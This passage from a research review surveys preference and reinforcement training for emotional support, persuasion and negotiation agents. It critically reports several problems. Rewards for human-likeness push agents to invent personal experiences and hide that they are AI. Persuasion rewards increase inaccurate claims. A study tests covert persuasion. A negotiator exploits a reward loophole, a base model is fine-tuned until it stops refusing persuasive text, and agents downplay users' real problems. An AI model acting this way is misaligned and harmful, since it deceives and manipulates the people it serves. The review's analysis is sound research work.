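In an example from the CSO data, a woman separating from her husband asks how to start healing. The simulated supporter gives the same reply under two strategies, "collaborative planning" and "avoid judgment and criticism", asking what small step she could take this week. Both are rejected examples, and the labels don't show whether the strategy or the wording was the problem.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, argue that such pairs confuse training. Suppose someone has just lost a job, and the preferred reply gently names how they feel. One rejected reply uses the same strategy but words it coldly. Another is well worded but uses the wrong strategy, offering a thoughtful suggestion too soon. DPO treats both as worse than the preferred reply without distinguishing the error in wording from the error in strategy.

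If the model writes a strategy $s$ and then a reply $a$ in context $c$, the log-ratio in the DPO loss splits into two parts:

$$
\log\rho(s,a\mid c) = \log\rho(s\mid c) + \log\rho(a\mid c,s)
$$

When both replies use the same strategy, the first part cancels, so the cold reply doesn't directly lower the probability of the right strategy, although Zhang and colleagues suggest it does. The early suggestion is a more serious problem. Training lowers the probability of its good wording as well as its strategy, so the model might write worse suggestions when they are appropriate.

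In the experiments, performance worsened in both cases. With Llama, adding rejected responses with the right strategy but poor wording raised the bias score from 0.22 to 0.29. Adding rejected responses with good wording but the wrong strategy lowered a model judge's empathy score from 2.38 to 2.22. The first effect may occur because the same weights control strategy and wording, or because a smaller share of the training pairs provides information about strategy.

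DecoupledESC uses one model, the planner, to pick the strategy and another, the generator, to write the reply. Both start with supervised training on ESConv. The researchers then build the preference pairs.

1. Fine-tuned models produce their own strategies and replies for the ESConv conversations.
2. A language model looks for psychological errors, guided by examples that three psychologists labelled.
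3. Unsuitable strategies become losers for the planner, giving 21,370 pairs.
4. The generator receives the human supporter's strategy. Its losers are replies that lack empathy, try to change the mood too early or sound like a template, giving 11,887 pairs.

The winner is always the human supporter's choice, so no simulated partner is needed, but the pairs don't show how the seeker would have responded to the alternative. In the generator's pairs, the winners are also about 50% longer than the losers, so the model could again be learning partly from length.

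These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Strategy accuracy is an F1 score weighted by how common each strategy is, and GPT-4.1-mini rated empathy and helpfulness on a five-point scale.

| Training | Bias | Strategy accuracy | Empathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, supervised | 0.26 | 24.5 | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| One model, DPO | 0.28 | 24.0 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| Two models, supervised | 0.23 | 26.0 | 2.39 | 1.95 |
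| Two models, DPO | 0.15 | 27.1 | 2.64 | 2.17 |

Splitting the choices between two models improved strategy and empathy, but helpfulness was slightly lower than with DPO on a single model. The pattern was the same with Qwen. Three licensed psychologists preferred the two-model version to single-model DPO for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. A model classified only 27% of the best system's replies as free of errors. The untrained Llama scored higher for professionalism, 3.21 to 2.73, perhaps because training on ESConv makes models write like crowdworkers.

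Choosing one strategy per message is a simplification. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports that 17.7% of ESConv's supporter messages use two or more strategies.

### Rewarding the agent for seeming human

Both methods can train an agent to mislead people about what it is. In CSO, the human-likeness score falls when a reply reveals that the supporter is a language model. In one of DecoupledESC's published preference pairs, the seeker asks what the supporter does to stay motivated. The human supporter answered from experience, so the pair trains the planner to choose self-disclosure over asking a question. A language model has no such experience and would have to invent some to disclose anything.

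Raters who judge a reply for warmth have little reason to object, and the seeker may find the story comforting. Trainers could avoid the problem fairly easily by removing self-disclosure from the list of strategies and human-likeness from the reward.

### Scoring more than the next reply

Two projects from 2026 look further ahead in the conversation, though neither uses DPO. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, build a similar search tree but train on every stretch of each conversation in it. A perfectly trained agent would choose each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total reward at the endings still reachable. If one strategy leads to endings worth 3 in total and the only other leads to endings worth 1, the agent would choose the first 75% of the time. This keeps some variety, which seems sensible when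 several strategies could help.

Removing this training objective lowered macro F1 on ESConv from 63.6 to 55.1. Human experts preferred the full system in 48.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o and preferred GPT-4o in 16.3%. However, the system also simulates several possible continuations before each reply, so training may not fully explain these results.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent called NeMo using online reinforcement learning, with separate scores for emotional relief and cognitive growth, meaning progress in how the person thinks about the problem. The simulated user is most open to guidance when moderately aroused and otherwise needs more soothing, so the weights on the two scores change with the user's arousal. NeMo scored 88.9 for relief and 69.3 for growth, compared with 74.0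 and 59.8 for RLVER, an earlier method that rewards only emotional improvement. With simulated users whose needs followed different patterns, NeMo's average lead fell from 12.2 points to 3.5, so much of its advantage seems specific to the users it trained with.

When a reply improves either relief or growth but worsens the other, NeMo weights the two scores equally. A gain of 0.4 in relief and a loss of 0.2 in growth still earn a reward of 0.1, so an improvement can make up for harm, although Bo and colleagues say the equal weighting prevents this. Trainers who build preference pairs could prevent it by requiring the winner to score at least as high as the loser on both.

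### Feeling better and coping better

A single conversation can show whether a reply recognises the person's feelings and whether the person reports less distress, but not whether they cope better the following week or come to depend on the agent. Distress can also fall because the agent plays down a real problem, a tactic that planners increasingly used in Huang and colleagues' simulations.

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, found a similar problem with DPO on single counselling replies. They studied motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking. The losing replies in their pairs were confrontational. A model judge rated the trained Qwen3-8B better than the untrained version at respecting the client in 61% of comparisons, but better at keeping sight of the client's goal in only 40%. All three models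 in the study became worse at keeping sight of the goal, while two became better at respecting the client.

In one example, a client plays down having five or six beers in an evening. The untrained model points out that this can still be binge drinking. The trained model replies "That's a good point" and drops the concern, and the client may well feel better afterward.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to preference optimization, but supervised training on good replies alone lowered persistence even further, to 35%, so the cause may be broader. Instructing the untrained model to respect the client's resistance raised the figure for respect to 81%, with no clear loss of persistence. The exact numbers are uncertain because three trained coders barely agreed about persistence.

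The human evaluations of these agents provide little evidence about lasting effects. Zhao and colleagues had crowdworkers judge their agents' output, while Zhang and colleagues used psychologists. The psychologists were better placed to spot poor advice, but they couldn't see whether anyone followed it. Four annotators compared NeMo's complete conversations with RLVER's, but the users were simulated. Liu and colleagues had real people chat with their supervised models. Participants preferred the model that chose a strategy before replying over one trained without strategies, by 51% to 34%, but the test didn't measure whether their distress fell or how they were doing later.

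Longer studies of other AI systems suggest problems that these evaluations could miss. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a participant complained that a companion agent suggested things she had already tried without success. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey with 439 people at follow-up, links sustained chatbot companionship to less human contact and, through that, to lower wellbeing. This link may partly reflect lonely people turning to chatbots.

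*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment, which gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. People who paused their AI use became less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after the pause ended. Their emotional state and other measures of wellbeing didn't change significantly. The experiment covered AI use in general, so it doesn't show that support agents cause loneliness. Researchers could test support agents in a similar way by randomly assigning people to an agent from before or after preference training, then asking weeks later about their distress, coping and how often they see friends.

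## Training for persuasion, and whether people are moved

A persuader tries to move someone toward a position or get them to do something, which is a clearer aim than a supporter has. Trainers can score success by stated agreement, measured change in attitude, or an action such as donating or buying. The main experiments so far haven't used multi-turn DPO. Persuaders trained in simulation learned through online reinforcement learning, while the studies with people used a reward model, supervised training or preference training on single texts. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) does use DPO, but to train listeners to resist false claims and accept sound ones.

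### Three ways to score persuasion

Stated agreement is the easiest score to collect. After each reply, trainers ask the simulated partner to rate its agreement with the claim. They can then rewind the conversation and try a second reply from the same point. If agreement rises from 2 to 3 out of 4 after one reply and stays at 2 after the other, trainers label the first reply as preferred in the preference pair. In online reinforcement learning, the increase in agreement can serve as the reward.

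To measure attitude change, researchers ask people to rate a claim before and after a conversation, and compare them with a control group that talked about something else. Trainers can't undo a conversation and try a different argument on the same person, so a preference pair built from these ratings usually compares two people who heard different arguments. Some of the difference in their ratings will come from the people rather than the arguments. To reduce this noise, trainers can keep only the pairs with a large difference, or fit a reward model to thousands of conversations so that individual differences average out.

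Actions are closest to what a persuader usually wants, but they are often rare. If 2% of customers buy, 98 conversations in every 100 get the same score, and few of them can form a useful pair. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025) works around this by training a model to predict how much a person would donate and using the predictions as rewards for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of dialogues. The predicted total was $508.78, compared with the $477.62 that people gave. The $31.16 gain is a prediction, so it is only as reliable as the model that produced it.

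### Rewarding each shift in agreement

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models to argue for controversial claims. The partner was Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions to start out opposed. After each of its turns, the partner rates its agreement with the claim $Q$ from 0 to 4, then does the same for the opposite claim, $\neg Q$. Language models sometimes agree with both, so the agreement score $S$ combines the two ratings:

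$$
S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}
$$

The reward for a reply is the change in $S$ as a share of the change that was still possible in that direction:

$$
r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if agreement rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}
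$$

A rise in agreement from 0.25 to 0.5 scores 0.33, while an equal rise from 0.75 to 1 scores 1. The researchers chose this scoring because they think agreement that is already high is harder to strengthen.

The conversations have several turns, but training uses only the immediate effect of each reply, so a question that sets up a strong argument two turns later may get no credit. DPO on single replies has the same weakness. Han and colleagues found it difficult to optimise whole conversations directly.

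ToMAP also gives the persuader information about its opponent. Before each reply, the persuader lists likely objections to the claim, and a small classifier estimates how strongly the opponent holds each one. The objections and estimates go into the persuader's prompt, and the persuader learns to use them through training with PPO, a standard form of online reinforcement learning.

The table shows how far agreement moved, in points out of 100, when each side took three turns. Each figure is an average over three collections of topics. Only the first partner took part in training.

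| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Supervised training | 10.1 | 6.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Supervised training | 10.5 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |
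| GPT-4o, for reference | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |

Supervised training on the models' own successful conversations improved persuasion only a little. Reinforcement learning improved it much more, and adding ToMAP's information about the opponent usually increased the gain. The Llama persuader also improved with both partners it had not trained with. But reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader less effective on Phi-4, and ToMAP only restored it to about its starting level.

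The effect also depends heavily on the partner, as GPT-4o moved Phi-4 more than seven times as far as it moved Llama. Han and colleagues defend the partner's ratings partly by arguing that models and people largely agree about which arguments are persuasive. That is somewhat reassuring, but a person can call an argument persuasive without changing their mind.

### Reading beliefs from the partner's probabilities

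Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, built a test environment called PersuArena and a training method called PROBE-RPO. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer wants the head of critical care to give up a sepsis detection protocol he helped invent. His hidden reason to refuse is that two patients had complications linked to the protocol last year, and a change might reopen the internal review. The medical officer's strongest argument is that the hospital faces an accreditation review, but any hint of an administrative motive makes the head of critical care more stubborn. The persuader doesn't see this part of his profile and has to discover what he objects to.

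The partner, Qwen3-14B, can accept, accept on one condition, reject, or end the conversation undecided. A reward based only on this final decision doesn't show which reply influenced it. To get a reward for each turn, the researchers copy the conversation after every partner reply, add a yes-or-no question, and read the probability the partner assigns to each answer. They then discard the copy, so the questions never affect the conversation.

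Three questions ask whether the persuader has understood the partner's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the partner feels more open to the proposal than before. The score for each question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The belief at turn $t$, written $B_t$, is the average of the three scores. The rewards are

$$
r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}, \qquad R = R_{\text{goal}} + R_{\text{strategy}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t
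$$

- $r_t$ is the reward for turn $t$, and $R$ is the reward for the whole conversation of $T$ turns.
- $R_{\text{goal}}$ is 3 for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection.
- $R_{\text{strategy}}$ runs from −2 to 2 and comes from a model judge that reads the transcript.
- $\lambda$ is the weight on belief changes, which is 0.5 in the main version.

If a reply moves the average belief from −0.6 to 0.4, it earns 0.5 before weighting. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the final and initial beliefs, so the persuader can't earn more by repeatedly losing and regaining the partner's sympathy. Their total is small next to the 3 points for acceptance, but the individual rewards show which replies helped. Training credits each reply with the belief changes from that turn on, relative to the average across several sampled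 conversations.

The persuader was Qwen3-4B, trained with a version of GRPO. These are its results on 120 new scenarios.

| Reward | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Belief changes only | 19.2% |
| Final decision only | 24.2% |
| Final decision and judge's score | 35.8% |
| All three (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted, for reference | 25.8% |

Compared with the next-best version, PROBE-RPO cut the share of conversations that ended undecided from 39.2% to 17.5%. Rejections also rose, from about 4% to 9%, so the persuader mainly learned to get a decision. When only belief changes were rewarded, many partners were sympathetic but wouldn't fully commit, and 37.5% accepted on a condition.

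The result depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered full acceptance to 30.0%, below the version without belief rewards. The researchers trained each setting only once and seem to have picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test scenarios. The gap between 52.5% and 35.8% is 20 of the 120 scenarios, so it is worth taking seriously, but its exact size is uncertain.

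The trained persuader asked open questions in about 80% of its first turns, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment. Liu and colleagues write that it learned this structure without explicit instruction about phases. That seems overstated, because its prompt includes the instruction "Diagnose first" and the judge gives higher scores for asking questions before arguing. They are more cautious in their appendix, where they note that success partly measures how well a model follows the advice in the prompt.

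### What simulated success predicts

Simulated success can show that one persuader is better than another, but it is a poor guide to how often either would succeed with a different partner. On a subset of 60 scenarios, the PROBE-RPO persuader won full acceptance from its training partner 52% of the time, from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45%. With each partner, it beat the prompted persuaders it was compared with.

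*A Thousand Faces* (2026) finds even larger differences between benchmarks. A DeepSeek model that planned its strategy succeeded in 89% to 100% of cases on three older simulated benchmarks, but in only 37% on a new one whose simulated people draw on detailed past experiences. Planning still scored higher than the two simpler prompting methods on all four. The ranking was less stable in the ToMAP experiments, where reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader better with two partners and worse with the third.

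None of these comparisons shows what would happen with people. Liu and colleagues didn't test their persuader on people, and the simulated clients in Ψ-Bench poorly predicted what would persuade particular individuals. Simulated partners also follow instructions about when to give in. PersuArena's partner, for example, accepts once the persuader has resolved every meaningful concern, but many people would still put off the decision or forget about it.

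*MADS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, comes closest to testing simulated training in real use. It generates sales conversations between a persuader and simulated customers, some with personalities based on zodiac signs or Myers-Briggs types, and uses the conversations for supervised fine-tuning of small models. On MakeMePay, a test in which one model asks another for a donation, Mistral-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 40% to 46%.

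In real insurance marketing, the share of customers who converted rose from 1.83% to 2.24%. Li and colleagues describe this as a 22.4% improvement, which amounts to about four more customers per thousand conversations. Distinguishing this difference from chance at such low rates would take roughly 9,000 conversations in each group. The two systems also differed in more than their training data. The new one was a single model that handled speech directly, while the old one passed an agent's text to a separate speech generator. Customers may have preferred a voice that sounded more natural or answered faster. The result is encouraging for the product but weak evidence that simulated practice makes a model more persuasive.

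### Learning from 56,283 conversations with people

Another approach is to train models directly on changes in people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

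The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o as a reward model that predicts, from a partial conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation will be. At each turn, the persuader writes 12 or 20 possible replies, and the reward model picks the one with the highest predicted effect. This isn't preference training, because the persuader's weights never change, but it uses the same kind of comparison between replies to one conversation history.

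Choosing replies this way increased the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 points on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.63 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. If so, their replies would also make weaker preference pairs.

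The researchers also tried supervised training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. It raised the open models' effect by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

The most persuasive methods tended to make models state more checkable claims. Models prompted to provide information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Methods based on listening to the person or appealing to their moral values did worse than this basic prompt. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average.

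Errors also increased with the number of claims. The reward model reduced the share of the open models' claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points, while supervised training raised it by 4.9. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

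The errors seem to be a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Removing the false claims might therefore reduce persuasiveness only slightly, but a reward for persuasion alone does not train the model to remove them.

Trainers could build DPO pairs from the replies that the reward model ranks highest and lowest for the same dialogue history. The policy would then probably learn to make more claims and become less accurate, unless the trainers also checked the facts. The experiments didn't test this.

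### Adding preference training to supervised training

One study has tested preference training for persuasion on people, though with written texts instead of conversations. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) compared models from three stages of training. They started with a Llama-3.1-8B model that another developer had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text until they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments using identity preference optimization (IPO).

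The arguments came from an earlier experiment by Anthropic in which people rated a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments for the same claim when their effects differed by more than 2 points on the rating scale, and labeled the one with the larger effect the winner.

IPO is a variant of DPO with this loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]
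$$

The symbols are the same as in DPO, apart from $\tau$, a positive number that sets a target for the gap between the two log-ratios. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at the target and rises again beyond it. With $\tau = 0.5$, the target is 1. A gap of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.64, a gap of 1 gives 0, and a gap of 2 gives 1. Because the loss rises beyond the target, training is less likely to widen the gap too far on a few pairs.

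The researchers randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to one of five kinds of text. Each person read one text on each of ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny, and rated their position before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to the reader's profile.

| Source of the text | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy-trained model | 0.103 |
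| The same model after persuasive supervised training | 0.178 |
| The same model after supervised training and IPO | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Supervised training on persuasive arguments produced a clear gain over the conspiracy-trained model, with $d = 0.30$, where $d$ is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. IPO added almost nothing, with $d = 0.03$, but judging by the published averages and group sizes, its true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain about three-quarters as large as the one from supervised training. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the supervised and IPO models to be equivalent.

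This result may not extend to multi-turn preference training, for three reasons. Writing a single text doesn't involve asking questions, responding to a reader's objections or waiting for the right moment, which are the skills that multi-turn training is supposed to improve. The IPO pairs came from the same small dataset as the supervised examples, so they offered little new information. They also contained other writers' arguments, and preference training on social dialogue worked better when the agent had produced both examples in each pair.

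IPO may also have changed the model very little. Its learning rate was a tenth of the lowest rate the researchers tried for the persuasive supervised training. They selected their settings with a judge that checked only whether the output was coherent, so the selection would not favor the most persuasive version.

The base model makes the comparison even stranger, because web pages about conspiracies are a poor template for a short political argument, so supervised training had a lot to correct. This could explain why supervised training helped here but not in the much larger British experiments, where the untrained models already wrote ordinary conversation. It is also surprising that GPT-4 didn't beat a neutral text, since single messages from GPT-4o moved people by roughly 7 points in the British work. The study shows that preference training doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive,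 but it wasn't preregistered and is too narrow to settle whether preference training can ever do so.

### Against expert persuaders

General-purpose models can already out-persuade experts without special training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared prompted models with several groups of people in text conversations about British policy. The table shows how many points out of 100 each group moved people's agreement, relative to an unrelated conversation.

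| Persuader | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

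Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when the other side was making things up.

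A policy trained for persuasion has to beat a good general model prompted to provide information, not just its own untrained version. A simple check on any reported gain is to compare the agents at equal message length, since the training may only have taught the policy to write more.

The researchers also measured real donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. However, giving away part of a small bonus is easier than giving from a bank account.

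Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation test, they instead told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Stated agreement may therefore be a poor substitute for actual donations when training a model to raise them.

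The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation test, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Training rewards that stop at the end of the conversation don't measure whether a change of mind lasts.

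### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks.

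One version of the assistant was instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the normal assistant throughout, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject. The models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were prompted but had no persuasion training.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, that is equivalent to about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to about 21 percentage points on the same question.

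Covert persuasion had few opportunities to work. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, since the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

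In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, and a similar prompt shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations, so the prompt wasn't simply ineffective. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a covert persuader trained for the task might do better than a prompted one. But better replies wouldn't give it many more chances to bring up the subject.

Pushing harder would also have a downside. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Simulated training usually leaves out both problems, because the partner is already discussing the right topic and cannot switch to another assistant.

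## Training for negotiation

Trainers can usually score a simulated negotiation without a model judge. A deal consists of prices, dates and quantities, and the simulator records what each is worth to both sides, so a formula can turn the final terms into a reward. No comparable formula exists for whether a reply was comforting or polite. Several recent projects use computed rewards for online reinforcement learning, and one used a computed score to choose preference pairs for a debt collector.

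### Computing the reward

A formula works only if the program can identify what the two sides agreed to. In ordinary conversation, "maybe $400" could be an offer, a guess or a remark about the market. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) therefore have agents make and accept offers through commands that are separate from the free-text conversation.

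Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to agree contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as a car's price, its interior and a service plan. Their reward is

$$
r = \begin{cases}\tilde{U} & \text{if there is a deal}\\ -0.3 & \text{if there is none}\end{cases}\;-\;0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{bad}}}{n_{\text{policy}}}\;-\;0.05\,\frac{\max(0,\,n-9)}{3}
$$

- $\tilde{U}$ is the contract's value to the seller, from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best.
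- $n_{\text{bad}}/n_{\text{policy}}$ is the share of the seller's turns that the program couldn't read.
- $n$ is the number of rounds, up to 12.

A contract worth 0.6 that took all 12 rounds, with one unreadable turn, earns 0.6 − 0.004 − 0.05 = 0.546.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in six settings, including haggling over Craigslist items, dividing camping supplies and scheduling meetings. (They call their method SocialRL, a name that Wang, Wang and colleagues also gave to a different method.) When only the price is at stake, their reward is the agent's share of the bargaining range. When there are several issues, they adjust for difficulty:

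$$
r = \frac{\sigma\!\left(\frac{z-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}{\sigma\!\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}
$$

Here $z$ is the agent's own score as a fraction of the maximum, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The reference score $m$ is what the agent could reasonably expect. When the two sides divide items, $m$ is usually the agent's best score from a split that wastes nothing and in which neither side prefers the other's share. A score of 0.6 gives 0.73 in a hard negotiation where $m$ is 0.4, but 0.35 in an easy one where $m$ is 0.8.

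These rewards, like the seller's share of the surplus, do not account for the other side's result or any lies told to reach the deal. Hua and colleagues use fairness to set the standard for the agent's result, but the agent gets no reward for leaving the other side a fair share.

A computed reward can also have loopholes. In the training program that Tabacof and Joglekar used, a seller could add new terms while accepting an offer, and the program applied them without the buyer's agreement. These additions had no effect in the final tests. Most sellers added terms to 10% or fewer of their acceptances in those tests, but a small model trained at ten times the standard learning rate did so in 56%. It had probably learned to exploit the loophole.

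### Preference pairs for a debt collector

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 975 synthetic cases modelled on a financial company's loan records for *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*. The debtor's agent, played by Qwen2.5-72B, sees the debtor's income, assets and reason for falling behind, while the creditor's agent sees only the debt. They negotiate four terms: a discount of up to 30%, the share to pay immediately, the deadline for that payment and the number of monthly instalments. A simple model then projects the debtor's finances over the next two years.

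Two indices summarise the result. The creditor's index combines the share of debt recovered, the share of debtors who can complete the plan, and the dates by which they have repaid 25%, 50% and all of it. The debtor's index falls as debtors spend more days in the two lowest asset bands (below 2,000 yuan and 2,000 to 5,000 yuan) and as their assets become less stable. Untrained models gave debtors too much time to repay. Qwen2.5-7B took 46 days on average to recover the first quarter of a debt, compared with 17 for two finance professionals.

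To correct this, the researchers built preference pairs from 585 training cases.

1. The larger Qwen model negotiates each case several times as the creditor, with prompts that range from strict to gentle.
2. The researchers discard incomplete and poor dialogues, pick the best for each debtor by a combined index, and keep the top 60% of those.
3. They split these dialogues into single replies, which become the winners.
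4. Qwen2.5-7B answers the same inputs under a deliberately defective prompt, and its replies become the losers.

They did this twice, once with the larger model negotiating alone and once with help from a planner, which classified the debtor and set limits, and a neutral judge, which criticised each offer. Each dataset has 437 pairs. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B either with DPO on single replies or with supervised training on the winner of each pair.

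| Collector | Creditor's index | Debtor's index | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 0.793 | 0.737 |
| Supervised, model alone | 0.763 | 0.429 | 0.708 |
| Supervised, model with help | 0.779 | 0.587 | 0.755 |
| DPO, model alone | 0.787 | 0.623 | 0.766 |
| DPO, model with help | 0.787 | 0.632 | 0.768 |
| Untrained, with planner and judge | 0.828 | 0.525 | 0.783 |

DPO beat supervised training on both indices, but every trained collector left debtors worse off than the untrained one. The creditor gained mainly from faster payment. With the better DPO collector, the first quarter of the debt arrived after 24 days instead of 46, while the share recovered rose only from 87.2% to 89.1%. Debtors spent an average of 5.6 days with less than 2,000 yuan, up from 2.8. That is a small part of two years, but because it is an average, a few debtors could still have been in serious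 trouble.

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the combined index, which is a weighted harmonic mean of the creditor's index $C$ and the debtor's index $D$:

$$
\text{Combined} = \frac{(1+\theta^2)\,C\,D}{C+\theta^2 D}
$$

The paper's formula has $2\theta^2$ where it should have $1+\theta^2$, which would give scores above 1. The paper sets $\theta$ to 2, giving the creditor four times the debtor's weight, and the corrected formula then reproduces the scores in its other tables. But the scores for the trained collectors fit $\theta = 3$, which gives the creditor nine times the debtor's weight. Recalculating the scores with different weights changes the conclusion.

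| Creditor's weight to debtor's | Untrained | DPO, model with help | Untrained, with planner and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.761 | 0.701 | 0.643 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.742 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.737 | 0.768 | 0.783 |

DPO barely helped the collector at the stated weights and made it clearly worse at equal weights. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because the debtor's index can in principle reach about 2, while the creditor's can't exceed 1. The combined index also determined which dialogues counted as winners, so the training data favored the creditor.

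### What defective prompts can teach

Wang and colleagues made a prompt defective by deleting an instruction, reversing one or adding a bad one. One reversed instruction tells the collector to approve requests without further consideration, and one added instruction tells it to set instalments to 24 months without negotiating.

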